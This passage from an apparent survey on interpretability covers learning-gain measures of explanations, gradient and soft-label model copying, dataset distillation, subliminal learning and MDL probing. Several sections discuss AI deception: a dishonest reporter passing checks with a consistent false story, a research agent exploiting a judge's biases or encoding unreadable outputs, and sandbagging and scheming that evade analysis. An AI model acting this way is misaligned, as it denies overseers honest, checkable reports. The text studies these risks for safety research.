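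Other repairs could be to penalise long or unpredictable answers, or to train a second network to recognise answers that don't sound human. But a strict length limit could also deprive the auxiliary model of honest detail, and a consistent, natural-sounding story would pass the other checks. The conditions that prevent collusion in machine teaching don't help here, because they assume every example is true, and nobody can check whether these answers are.

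The argument is deliberately pessimistic. A proposal fails if anyone can describe a plausible situation in which training would favour a dishonest reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says that such situations may or may not come up in practice. The counterexamples therefore show that usefulness to another AI can't guarantee honest or readable answers. Experiments are needed to find out how often training would produce a code, and the SMaT results provide little evidence because that explainer couldn't choose its words.

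### Making the model itself easier to learn from

Another idea, from discussion on AI safety forums, is to change the model being explained as well as its explanations. Several smaller models with different architectures learn to imitate a large model. The large model then trains both to do its own task and to make their imitation more accurate. It should learn to represent information in a form that other systems learn easily, and proponents hope that people would find this form easier to read too.

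Suppose ten neurons jointly represent ten concepts, but each neuron responds to a mixture of them. A student has to learn to separate the concepts before it can use any of them. If each neuron represented one concept, the student could skip this step, and a researcher would also find the neurons easier to understand. A company could also benefit commercially, because it could more easily copy the large model's abilities into cheaper models.

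A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that making activations easy to learn from would also make them readable. The sceptic argued that parts of the brain seem to train other parts in a similar way, and that the regions most involved in this are among those that took neuroscientists longest to understand. Activations with only a few active neurons may be easier both to learn from and to read, but the sceptic would be surprised if the most efficient arrangement were also the easiest for humans to read. The proposer answered that the brain is a poor comparison because it doesn't train its representations to be easy to learn from.

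A simple case supports the sceptic. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b, where a and b are two concepts. Half the sum of these neurons is a, and half their difference is b. Many networks begin by taking weighted sums of their inputs, so a student of this kind could separate the concepts in its first layer with almost no difficulty. Training the large model to help that student would then do little to make it give each concept its own neuron, and a person inspecting the neurons one at a time would see only mixtures. Messier, nonlinear mixtures would be harder for the student to separate, so the training might still remove those.

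Using students with several architectures should discourage representations that suit only one of them, but a representation could still suit every network without suiting people. For example, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' image students agreed with their teacher slightly more often after copying its raw activations than after copying its heatmaps. Changing the large model's training could also make it worse at its main job. Using a separate reporter avoids this problem.

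### Rewarding interpretability research for the work it saves

*Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a forum post from 2025, proposes using a gain of this kind to train an AI to do interpretability research. It assumes AI systems about as good as expert human researchers. One such system, the research agent, invents methods for analysing a target model. A separate execution agent then uses the results on tasks that the research agent has never seen.

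The procedure repeats these steps:

1. The research agent proposes an interpretability method, I, in the form of code.
2. The program runs I on the target model M and stores the result, I(M). This could be a set of circuits, or a sparse autoencoder that breaks the model's activations into features.
3. The execution agent attempts each unseen task without the method, and the program records its performance and the computation it used.
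4. The execution agent attempts the same tasks with I and I(M).
5. The research agent receives a reward that grows with the improvement in performance and the computation saved.

One task might be to estimate the highest score the target model could reach on a test with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the model's success. A task has to take a lot of work to solve by observing the model's behaviour, but little work to check. Knowledge of the model's internals also has to be able to speed up solving it, at least in principle. The post suggests that about 25 tasks would be enough.

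The reward counts computation because the execution agent could probably solve many of the tasks by brute force. Suppose it can estimate the best possible score by trying 1,000 prompts, and an analysis of the target model identifies the 50 worth trying. Its final estimate may be no better, but it needs only a twentieth of the trials. A footnote in *Prospects for Alignment Automation* suggests penalising sample complexity instead of computation. In a later comment, the author explains that the execution agent might have a limited number of queries to the target model. The reward would then measure examples saved, here also by a factor of 20.

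Testing on unseen tasks makes it hard to score well with a trick that solves only one problem. A probe trained to predict the answer to a particular task would score poorly, while one that measured the target model's confidence across many subjects could score higher and would also reveal something about the model. The post excludes tasks that need an AI judge, because the research agent could learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of explaining the target model.

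The execution agent stays fixed, so it can't learn a private encoding during training. But it receives the code for I along with the stored analysis, and that code could include a program for decoding the analysis. I(M) could then be numbers that no person could follow and still make the agent faster. The method also isn't penalised for the computation used to produce I(M), so a simpler analysis doesn't directly earn a higher reward.

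One reader of the post similarly objected that nothing required I(M) to be interpretable in any straightforward way. The author agreed that the output might not count as interpretability in the current sense, but thought the word still fitted because the method must analyse the target model's weights and another agent must be able to use the result without special training. Another commenter warned that a better score on a metric must be accompanied by better human comprehension.

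The post estimates how things might turn out if the training succeeded and produced methods far better than human ones:

| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| A complete account of the network in terms that match human concepts | 5% |
| General structures, such as improved versions of circuits or features, that account for much of the network's performance | 35% |
| A collection of separate tools for different tasks, with no systematic insight that human researchers could use | 25% |
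| Optimisation methods that beat interpretability on every task | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

The author therefore puts a combined 40% probability on the two outcomes that would explain the network, and another 40% on the two in which the reward rises without a general explanation. The author suggests that penalising the length of I(M), or using a more refined measure of compression, could prevent the less helpful outcomes. A short analysis would have less room for separate tools, but it could still be hard to read.

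Even general structures might miss what safety researchers most want to find. The author expects an analysis that helps estimate a model's best performance to also help detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, because both depend on how the model stores its abilities. Scheming towards a distant goal is a harder case. If the goal spans a period ten times longer than any training input, an analysis could speed up every training task without representing the goal.

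## Speed-ups that come without an explanation

The codes in the vault example are hypothetical, but students already learn quickly from signals that no person could read. Some are long lists of numbers that describe the teacher exactly, and others look like noise or like data about an unrelated subject. Several of them reduce the number of examples a student needs by far more than highlighted words do.

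### Gradients

A model's gradient at an input is a list of numbers, one for each part of the input, giving how fast the output changes as that part changes. Researchers often turn gradients into saliency maps for people to look at, but a student can use the raw numbers directly.

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, has one weight for each input feature. Its gradient is w at every input, so a single gradient reveals the whole model. Each output gives only one equation in the unknown weights, so a student who sees only outputs needs as many outputs as there are weights. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) compares one gradient query with 784 label queries. Using the gradient reduces only the number of queries, because one gradient contains 784 numbers, as many as the 784 outputs combined.

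Milli and colleagues then proved a result for networks with one hidden layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0).

Unit i is off wherever Aᵢ·x is negative. The boundary between on and off is flat, so the h boundaries cut the space of inputs into cells. Inside a cell the network is linear, and its gradient is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are on. The student can use this to find the units one at a time:

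1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Search along it, halving the interval each time, for a point where the gradient changes. The line crosses one unit's boundary there.
3. Subtract the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. Only one unit has switched, so the difference is wᵢAᵢ or its negative.
4. Continue along the line until every unit has turned up, then use 2h of the network's outputs to work out the signs.

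With gradients, the number of queries grows as h log h, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of input features. Without gradients, it grows at least as fast as h times the number of features. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 weights, while h log h is about 660, ignoring constants. The proof requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, which excludes networks with more hidden units than inputs. The student must also be able to choose its inputs and receive exact gradients.

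For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's gradients as well as its outputs. A convolutional network, a common design for images, needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 1,000 label queries. On CIFAR-10, the same design needed 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 label queries, and for two larger networks gradients reduced the number of queries by about a factor of 10. Gradients also helped when the queries were random noise instead of images. The student then recognised 84% of digits after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 label queries.

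These scores measure how often the student recognised the image correctly, so they don't establish that it shared the teacher's mistakes. An exact copy would share them, and would pass two of the four tests of understanding, because it could predict what the teacher would do in new cases and if someone changed the input. It would fail the other two, because having the copy doesn't enable anyone to name the features that cause an output, and a person couldn't use ten lists of 784 numbers to predict the teacher. For a smaller model, such as a linear one with five named features, the gradient would make a good explanation, because it is a short list of weights that a person can read.

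Security researchers study the same gains as a threat, since a company that publishes explanations may be helping attackers copy its model. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations, 13 of which try to copy a model. They measure an explanation's contribution by comparing the same attacker with and without it, using the same two readings as the learning gain, but they treat a high score as a security risk rather than a point in the explanation's favour.

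The attacks don't all succeed. On one set of census records, an attacker who received counterfactuals (similar inputs that get a different answer) reached about 93% agreement with 1,000 queries. In another attack, importance scores for individual pixels didn't help. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies changed the training method or the choice of queries when they added explanations, so part of the reported gain may not come from the explanations.

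### Soft labels

A teacher's full list of class probabilities, the soft labels used in generalised distillation, can save almost as many examples as gradients do. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) tested soft labels on a speech task, in which a network assigned short slices of recorded speech to one of 14,000 categories. A network trained on all the data, about 700 million examples, got 58.9% right. Training on 3% of the data gave 44.5%, but adding soft labels from a model trained on everything raised this to 57.0%. The soft labels summarised what that model had learned from the full dataset, although the student itself saw few examples.

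An ordinary label names one class, while a soft label also shows which wrong answers are nearly right. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. The classifier might give one handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, and do the reverse for another 2. Such small probabilities barely affect training, so the researchers raise the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even.

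A student can even learn a class it has never seen. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from a student's training images. The student still learned what a 3 looks like from how closely other digits resembled one, and it recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. Most of its errors arose because it had also learned to treat 3 as a very unlikely answer. When the researchers raised the single constant responsible to the value that worked best on the test images, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes.

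This student predicts new cases very well but would fail at naming causes. A soft label shows that a particular 2 looks a little like a 3, but not which stroke causes the resemblance. A person could learn something from ten probabilities beside a picture of a digit, but nobody could learn much from 14,000 probabilities for each slice of sound. The experiments don't show whether the student would respond to edited inputs as the teacher does.

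### Synthetic training images

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018), in *Dataset Distillation*, compressed a whole training set into a few artificial images. They started with a network whose initial weights θ₀ they knew. The network takes one training step on the artificial images x̃, which gives it the weights

θ₁ = θ₀ − η ∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀),

where ℓ is the loss and η the step size. A program then adjusts the pixels of x̃, and η, to make the loss of θ₁ on the real images as small as possible. Scaffold-Maximizing Training has a similar inner and outer loop, but it can only reweight attention heads, while this program can set every pixel freely.

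A few such steps on ten artificial images, one for each digit, brought a network to 94% accuracy, compared with 99% for the full set of 60,000 real images. The ten images often look like random noise because they encode the network's starting weights as well as the digits.

One false example can teach a student as much as a whole dataset. In an invented case, a linear student has two weights, both starting at 0, and the right weights are 3 and −2. The student is trained on the input (3, −2) with the label 1. It predicts 0, so its error is 1, and one training step with a step size of 1 adds the input to its weights, which become exactly 3 and −2. The label is wrong, since the right model outputs 13 for that input, but the student reaches the right weights because the input is a copy of them. A student whose weights both start at 1 already predicts 1 for this input, so its error is 0 and its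 weights don't change.

Wang and colleagues proved that for a linear model to reach the best weights in a single step from any starting point, it needs at least as many artificial examples as input features, or 784 for the digits. Real networks start from a narrower range of weights, and 100 images made for that range brought new networks to 80% accuracy. Those images also looked more like digits.

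Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, found that networks trained on real photographs could classify most distilled images correctly. By tracing the influence of single images, they linked one to recognising yellow cars and another to recognising cars in parking lots. But much of the benefit came from pixel values too bright or too dark to appear in a real photograph. When they clipped these values to the displayable range, the accuracy of students trained on one set fell from 58% to 44%. Adding between 2 and 50 real photographs per class to ten distilled ones could also make the student worse.

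The student in these experiments passes the prediction test, at least when it starts with suitable weights. But a person who studied ten noisy images would learn nothing about how to recognise a digit, and could not name a feature that matters or predict the effect of changing one.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that never mention them. They called this subliminal learning. The usual experiment, as Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe it, runs as follows:

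1. A hidden instruction gives the teacher a preference, such as a love of cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of number sequences, adding up to ten numbers of at most three digits each.
3. A filter discards any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student that starts as the same model, without the hidden instruction, trains on the sequences.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

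Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 sequences containing only numbers. A student that could change only a very small set of added weights, known as a rank-1 adapter, answered "cat" 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that could change all its weights. If the teacher always answers "cat", the first student's simulation accuracy on these questions is 87%.

The difference between the two students led to a dispute. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest for adapters of medium size and vanished when students could change all their weights, and concluded that it was a by-product of adapters. Feng and colleagues reproduced the pattern, then showed that the pattern disappeared once they chose a suitable learning rate for each adapter size. With 500,000 sequences, students that could change all their weights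 acquired the preference too. The effect can still be fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT answered "wolf" 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why a shared starting point should matter. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the preference. This change shifts the outputs on any set of inputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight. A student that starts at θ and learns to match the shifted outputs takes a step in the direction JᵀJΔ. The dot product of that step with Δ is ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's weights, even if the inputs have nothing to do with cats. This guarantee no longer holds if the student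 has different starting weights, because its J is then different.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much a shared start matters, using the small language models Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in points |
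| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is far stronger with one. The last column includes only successful runs, so it overstates the results in the lower rows, where most runs did not beat the controls.

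Researchers disagree about whether the numbers mean anything. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to the weights that teacher and student shared. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another, whereas noise should have weakened a signal that relied on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives. They infer that the signal travels through accidental connections shared by teacher and student, though they tried only one way of adding noise and about eight animals.

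Other results suggest that the connections behind the transfer are not purely accidental. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher used each number overall. Pythia students retained 40% to 92% of the transfer, and OLMo students 5% to 36%. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of teachers with a favourite colour often came to prefer similar colours.

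Either way, a reader gets no explanation from the sequences. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of them into a model's prompt, and the model could not identify the teacher's preference. A student trained on the numbers can predict the teacher's favourite animal without being able to name the hidden instruction that caused the preference. The student is also a poor guide to what the teacher would do under changed conditions, since a new prompt can remove what the student learned.

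### Possible safeguards

Restricting the format of explanations handles some of these cases but not all. Once gradients were reduced to highlighted words, they barely helped Pruthi and colleagues' main student. But subliminal learning still occurs through short lists of numbers, and it is hard to think of a narrower format. Both highlighted words and lists of numbers can carry far more information than the student needs.

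Another reply is to use students that differ from the teacher. This removes most of the subliminal signal in number sequences, as the table shows. It also helps with distilled images, which have to look more like digits to work for unfamiliar networks. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge model could pass a preference to a student just by scoring its answers, but detected no transfer when the judge and student were built on different models.

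Using a student unlike the teacher gives less protection against unexplained speed-ups when the signal describes the teacher's function itself, since any learner can use that. Hinton and colleagues' soft labels helped a network smaller than the teacher. Milli and colleagues' two-layer student needed about a hundredth as many queries to copy a one-layer teacher when it was given gradients, though one pair of larger networks showed little benefit. Soft labels can also transfer preferences from one model to a different one. Tang and colleagues found such transfer in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the student gained more than it did from a teacher built on its own base model. Part of this was ordinary leakage, because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers removed the names in a related experiment, transfer fell sharply.

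Requiring a signal that people can read addresses the problem most directly, but readable text may work for reasons a reader can't see. In experiments on phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference answered ordinary questions, and a filter removed every answer that referred to the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired it, including students built on other models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) connects this transfer between models with the broad range of questions. Feng and colleagues report that people and language models can often find subtle traces of the preference by reading such answers closely, so the filter had missed some readable content. The number sequences contain no such traces, and they transfer preferences poorly between models.

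A researcher can check which part of a signal affects the learner by destroying details a reader wouldn't notice. Hadley and Gultepe cite findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the subliminal signal. A true explanation should survive a paraphrase, because the new wording gives the same reasons. A similar check, cutting off the undisplayable pixel values in distilled images, shrank the gain. Other checks are also needed, since soft labels would survive small changes and still be unreadable.

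Researchers may also be able to read the signal from the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies acquired preferences from the change in a student's weights, without looking at the training data. Hadley and Gultepe could do something similar when they created the teacher's preference by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. The student's changes then pointed to words such as "Cats" and "DOG". When they used a written instruction instead, the words were mostly unrelated. A learning gain would be the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the student has become any easier to read than the teacher.

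### Whether a copy is a kind of knowledge

Hinton and colleagues offer a reason to take these gains more seriously. They argue that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights, but that it is better to think of this knowledge as "a learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors". On this view, a student that gives the same output as the teacher for every input has all the teacher's knowledge, whether it learned from explanations, gradients or noise.

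The view fits distillation well, since distillation aims to produce a smaller network that does the same job. A full copy is also useful to a researcher who has only paid access to the original, because they can run unlimited experiments on the copy. If the copy is exact, its output on any changed input will match the original's, whereas most explanations can't predict the original's behavior that reliably.

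But interpretability researchers want to understand the teacher itself, and a copy has only the teacher's knowledge of digits or speech. They usually have access to the teacher and still can't say why it gives the answers it does. Even a copy that always gives the same answers therefore adds to their understanding only if it takes a form they can work with, such as a short decision tree or a linear model with a few named features.

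Most of the students described here aren't full copies either. A network that recognises 95% of digits after ten gradients may treat unusual images quite differently from its teacher, and a student that acquires a love of cats has acquired only one trait. The strongest case for treating copying as knowledge is Milli and colleagues' proof that a student can recover each unit's boundary and weight in a network with one hidden layer. If the network had three units and a few named inputs, a person could read the result and see how it works. But with 100 units and 784 pixels, they would have 78,500 numbers to interpret, even though the student had copied the network just as completely.

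## Probes: how many labels a model's internals save

A researcher who copies a network still has thousands of numbers to interpret. A more modest aim is to find out whether the network's internals encode one property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Here the student is a probe, which researchers train on activations from one layer while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the activations encode the property clearly, the probe should need few labelled examples to learn it.

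### High accuracy on meaningless labels

Researchers usually report a probe's final accuracy, but Voita and Titov (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* that this number can be misleading. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that turns each word of a sentence into three vectors. The layer 0 vector depends only on the word itself, while the layer 1 and 2 vectors also depend on the words around it. The probe had to give each of 950,028 words one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

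For comparison, they used a control task that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019. It gives every distinct word a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with such tags, so a probe can only memorise them. Yet at layer 0 the probe scored 96.3% on the random tags and 93.7% on the real ones.

The result makes sense given that a word has the same layer 0 vector in every sentence. The vector therefore identifies the word, and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units is large enough to memorise a tag for each word. The real tag of a word like "run" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 has no information about.

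Layers differ in how much work it takes to extract a property from their activations. Measuring how much information the activations contain doesn't capture this difference. An encrypted message, for example, contains the enemy's plan, but reading it requires breaking the code. Whitney and colleagues point out that processing an input can never add information about its label, so if layers are judged by information alone, the raw text is always at least as good as any of them.

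Earlier researchers tried to account for the probe's own work by using smaller probes or less training data, which makes memorising harder, but the result then depends on the settings they choose. When Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs at layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones.

### Adding up the bits

Voita and Titov instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If the sender also has the activations and both use the same probe, which gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. The label takes 1 bit when p is 50%, about 0.1 bits when p is 93%, and 6.6 bits when the probe is confidently wrong and p is only 1%.

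Bob has no trained probe at the start, but he can train one on the labels he has already received:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its starting weights and how to train it.
2. Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses this probe's probabilities to encode the next block.
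5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

If the blocks end at labels t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Nobody actually sends a message. The researcher just trains the probes and adds up the bits, and a lower total, or description length, means that the property is easier to extract.

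Here is an invented example with 80 yes-or-no labels and two layers, A and B.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Layer A: bits per label | Layer A: bits | Layer B: bits per label | Layer B: bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Next 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Next 20 | 20 | 0.3 | 6 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Last 40 | 40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |
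| Total | | | 26 | | 37 |

Sending the labels without a probe would take 80 bits. The two probes end up equally good, so a test of final accuracy would show no difference between the layers. Using layer B takes 11 more bits because its probe needed more labels before it improved.

The result depends on having several blocks. If Alice had sent the labels in two blocks of 40, both layers would have taken the same 40 + 4 = 44 bits. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) makes the same point about a single training block followed by a single test block, where the measure reduces to ordinary loss on held-out data. Smaller blocks also show how quickly a learner finds the pattern. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling until they reach 100% of the data.

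Part of the total can be attributed to learning the rule. Suppose Alice uses 0.1 bits per label to send the 80 labels with the final probe. If Bob had that probe from the start, she would need only 8 bits, so the other 18 bits with layer A and 29 with layer B went to learning the rule.

Learning theory relates these bits to the number of examples a learner needs. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), if a rule takes k bits to write down, a learner that picks the shortest rule fitting its data needs on the order of k/ε examples to reduce its error to ε. The conjunction example fits this pattern. Picking one of its 180 candidate rules takes about 7.5 bits, but only 2 once an explanation has named the two features.

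Voita and Titov used a second method, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones. The two methods gave similar totals, which suggests that needing few examples and needing only a small probe both reflect a strong pattern in the data.

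### Random labels and random networks

The table compares accuracy with description length for ELMo's three layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 | 717,000 |

At layer 0, encoding the random tags took 75% more bits than encoding the real ones, even though the probe was more accurate on the random tags. Layers 1 and 2 were almost tied on accuracy for the real tags, and their order changed when Voita and Titov reran the training with a different random seed, but the real tags took fewer bits to encode from layer 1 every time.

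They also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. Probes of the random version did surprisingly well, labeling parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy at layer 1, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. The description lengths, measured here on a larger collection of texts, differ more clearly.

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, random weights | Layer 1, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
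| Part of speech | 462,000 bits | 294,000 bits | 192,000 bits |
| Type of phrase | 1,149,000 bits | 1,081,000 bits | 570,000 bits |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 175,000 bits | 106,000 bits | 74,000 bits |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 60,000 bits | 65,000 bits | 51,000 bits |

Voita and Titov conclude that the random network gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. This is true of their compression ratio, which is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. It isn't true of the bits saved on parts of speech, where the random network saves 168,000 bits over layer 0, or 62% of what the trained network saves. On types of phrase, it saves only 12% as much as the trained network.

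Random weights probably help because they mix each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors, and the neighbours show whether "run" is a noun or a verb. So a large saving in labels over layer 0 doesn't prove that training taught the network about parts of speech. A random network is a fairer baseline than layer 0, much as random highlights were for the attribution methods.

### Description length depends on the size of the dataset

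Whitney and colleagues object that the ranking can change with more labels. They repeated the part-of-speech test on ELMo with different amounts of data, and they report their totals in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| ELMo layer | Description length, 461 examples | Description length, 474,838 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 885 | 92,403 | more than 474,838 |
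| 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 | 474,838 |

Description length is the area under the curve of loss against number of examples, so it depends on how many examples the researcher uses. Layer 0 looks best with 461 examples and worst with 474,838. Description length can also give a different ranking from the final loss. On the handwritten digits described earlier, the raw pixels had a lower loss than the autoencoder code after 31,936 examples, but the autoencoder code still had a slightly smaller description length because its loss was lower early on.

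The total also keeps growing after the probe has stopped improving, unless its predictions become perfect. Suppose Alice sends another 1,000 labels in the invented example, at 0.1 bits each. The totals rise to 126 bits for layer A and 137 bits for layer B. Layer B's total is now 9% higher than layer A's instead of 42% higher, although neither probe has learned any faster or slower.

Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that start from a target loss, ε. One is sample complexity, which the table's last column gives for ε = 0.1. The other, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

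Σ max(L(i) − ε, 0),

where L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. With a target of 0.2 bits, layer A's surplus is 8 + 4 + 2 = 14 bits and layer B's is 8 + 7 + 10 = 25. Sending more labels at 0.1 bits each changes neither figure. If the labels run out before the probe reaches the target, both measures return only a lower bound. With 461 examples, a researcher would learn that there wasn't enough data to judge any of ELMo's layers, and wouldn't be tempted to pick layer 0.

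These measures still require choosing ε, and when learning curves cross, as they did for the handwritten digits, that choice can determine which representation ranks higher. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε by what an application needs, or by the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs. This at least makes the choice explicit. They acknowledge that the results also depend on the probe's design.

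### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A property can be easy to extract and still have no effect on the model's output. Hewitt and Liang's probe predicted random tags from layer 0 of ELMo with 96.3% accuracy. ELMo can't have been using those tags, because they have nothing to do with how it learned to process language.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked whether a model goes on to rely on the features that are easiest to extract. In each of their tasks, one feature of a sentence (the target) always determines the label, and another (the spurious feature) usually accompanies it. For example, the target might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds"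 makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves the singular noun "lawyer" in place. Such counterexamples are the model's only evidence that the spurious feature doesn't determine the label.

The researchers divided the spurious feature's description length by the target's, so a high ratio means the target is relatively easy to extract. They then fine-tuned models on data in which 0% to 50% of the sentences were counterexamples, and recorded the smallest share at which the model learned the target almost perfectly. Across 20 datasets, the correlation between the ratio and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The easier the target was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the models tended to need. When the target was easier to extract than the spurious feature, T5 learned it even without counterexamples.

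The effect was stronger in an artificial task, where a small network classified sequences of ten numbers and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, its labels took about 290 bits to encode, and 200 counterexamples among 200,000 sequences were enough to stop the network from relying on the spurious feature. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the labels took about 398,000 bits, and the network kept making mistakes even when a large share of the data contradicted the spurious feature. That is nearly twice as many bits as sending the labels without any model would take, because networks trained on the small early blocks often gave high probability to the wrong label.

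These results are better evidence of what a model will learn next than of what it uses now. Lovering and colleagues calculated description lengths by training the entire model, whereas a probe leaves the model's weights fixed. They therefore correlated the results of two ways of fine-tuning the same model, and it may not be very surprising that a feature the model learns quickly in isolation is also the one it uses when a second feature is available. They add that they haven't shown that extractability causes the model to prefer a feature.

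Later work found similar patterns in other settings. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the method to models that learn from rewards. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict which features a learner will rely on as the amount of training data changes. These features include shortcuts, such as classifying an image by the water in its background.

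In other cases, extractability and use move in opposite directions. Debiasing methods try to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, such as treating a negation word as a sign that two sentences contradict each other. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found, using linear probes, that such shortcuts became easier to extract after debiasing. Someone who looked only at the probes would think that debiasing had made the models rely on the shortcuts more.

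To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines this with description length in a study of Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The researchers compare the bits needed for a real property of the signal and for a control task. They also look for an adjustment to the activations, h → Ph + b, after which no linear probe can read the property. If the forecasts stay the same, the model probably wasn't using the property, at least in a form that a linear probe could detect.

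### Scoring highlights in bits

Researchers now use description length to score explanations other than activations. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. They gave language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, such as one that put a Welsh football club's headquarters in Ankara. A model could answer from the passage or from memory. A probe then predicted which source the model had used, given the importance scores of the passage's five most highlighted tokens (words or parts of words). The explanation's score was the average description length in bits per answer.

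The researchers also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the source the highlights removed, and the two measures showed similar trends. Feature ablation, which masks one token at a time, typically removed about 20%. Their own method, MechLight, which shows where one selected attention head looks, removed about 17%. Integrated gradients and a simpler attention method removed about 9%, although attention and integrated gradients had done best with Pruthi and colleagues' students. An attribution that helps a student learn about film reviews may therefore reveal little about where an answer came from.

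Leakage may also inflate MechLight's score. MechLight selects a head that promotes the passage's answer if the model gave that answer, and a head that promotes the remembered answer if the model gave that one. A probe could then score well by learning to tell the two kinds of head apart.

### Sparse autoencoders with few labels

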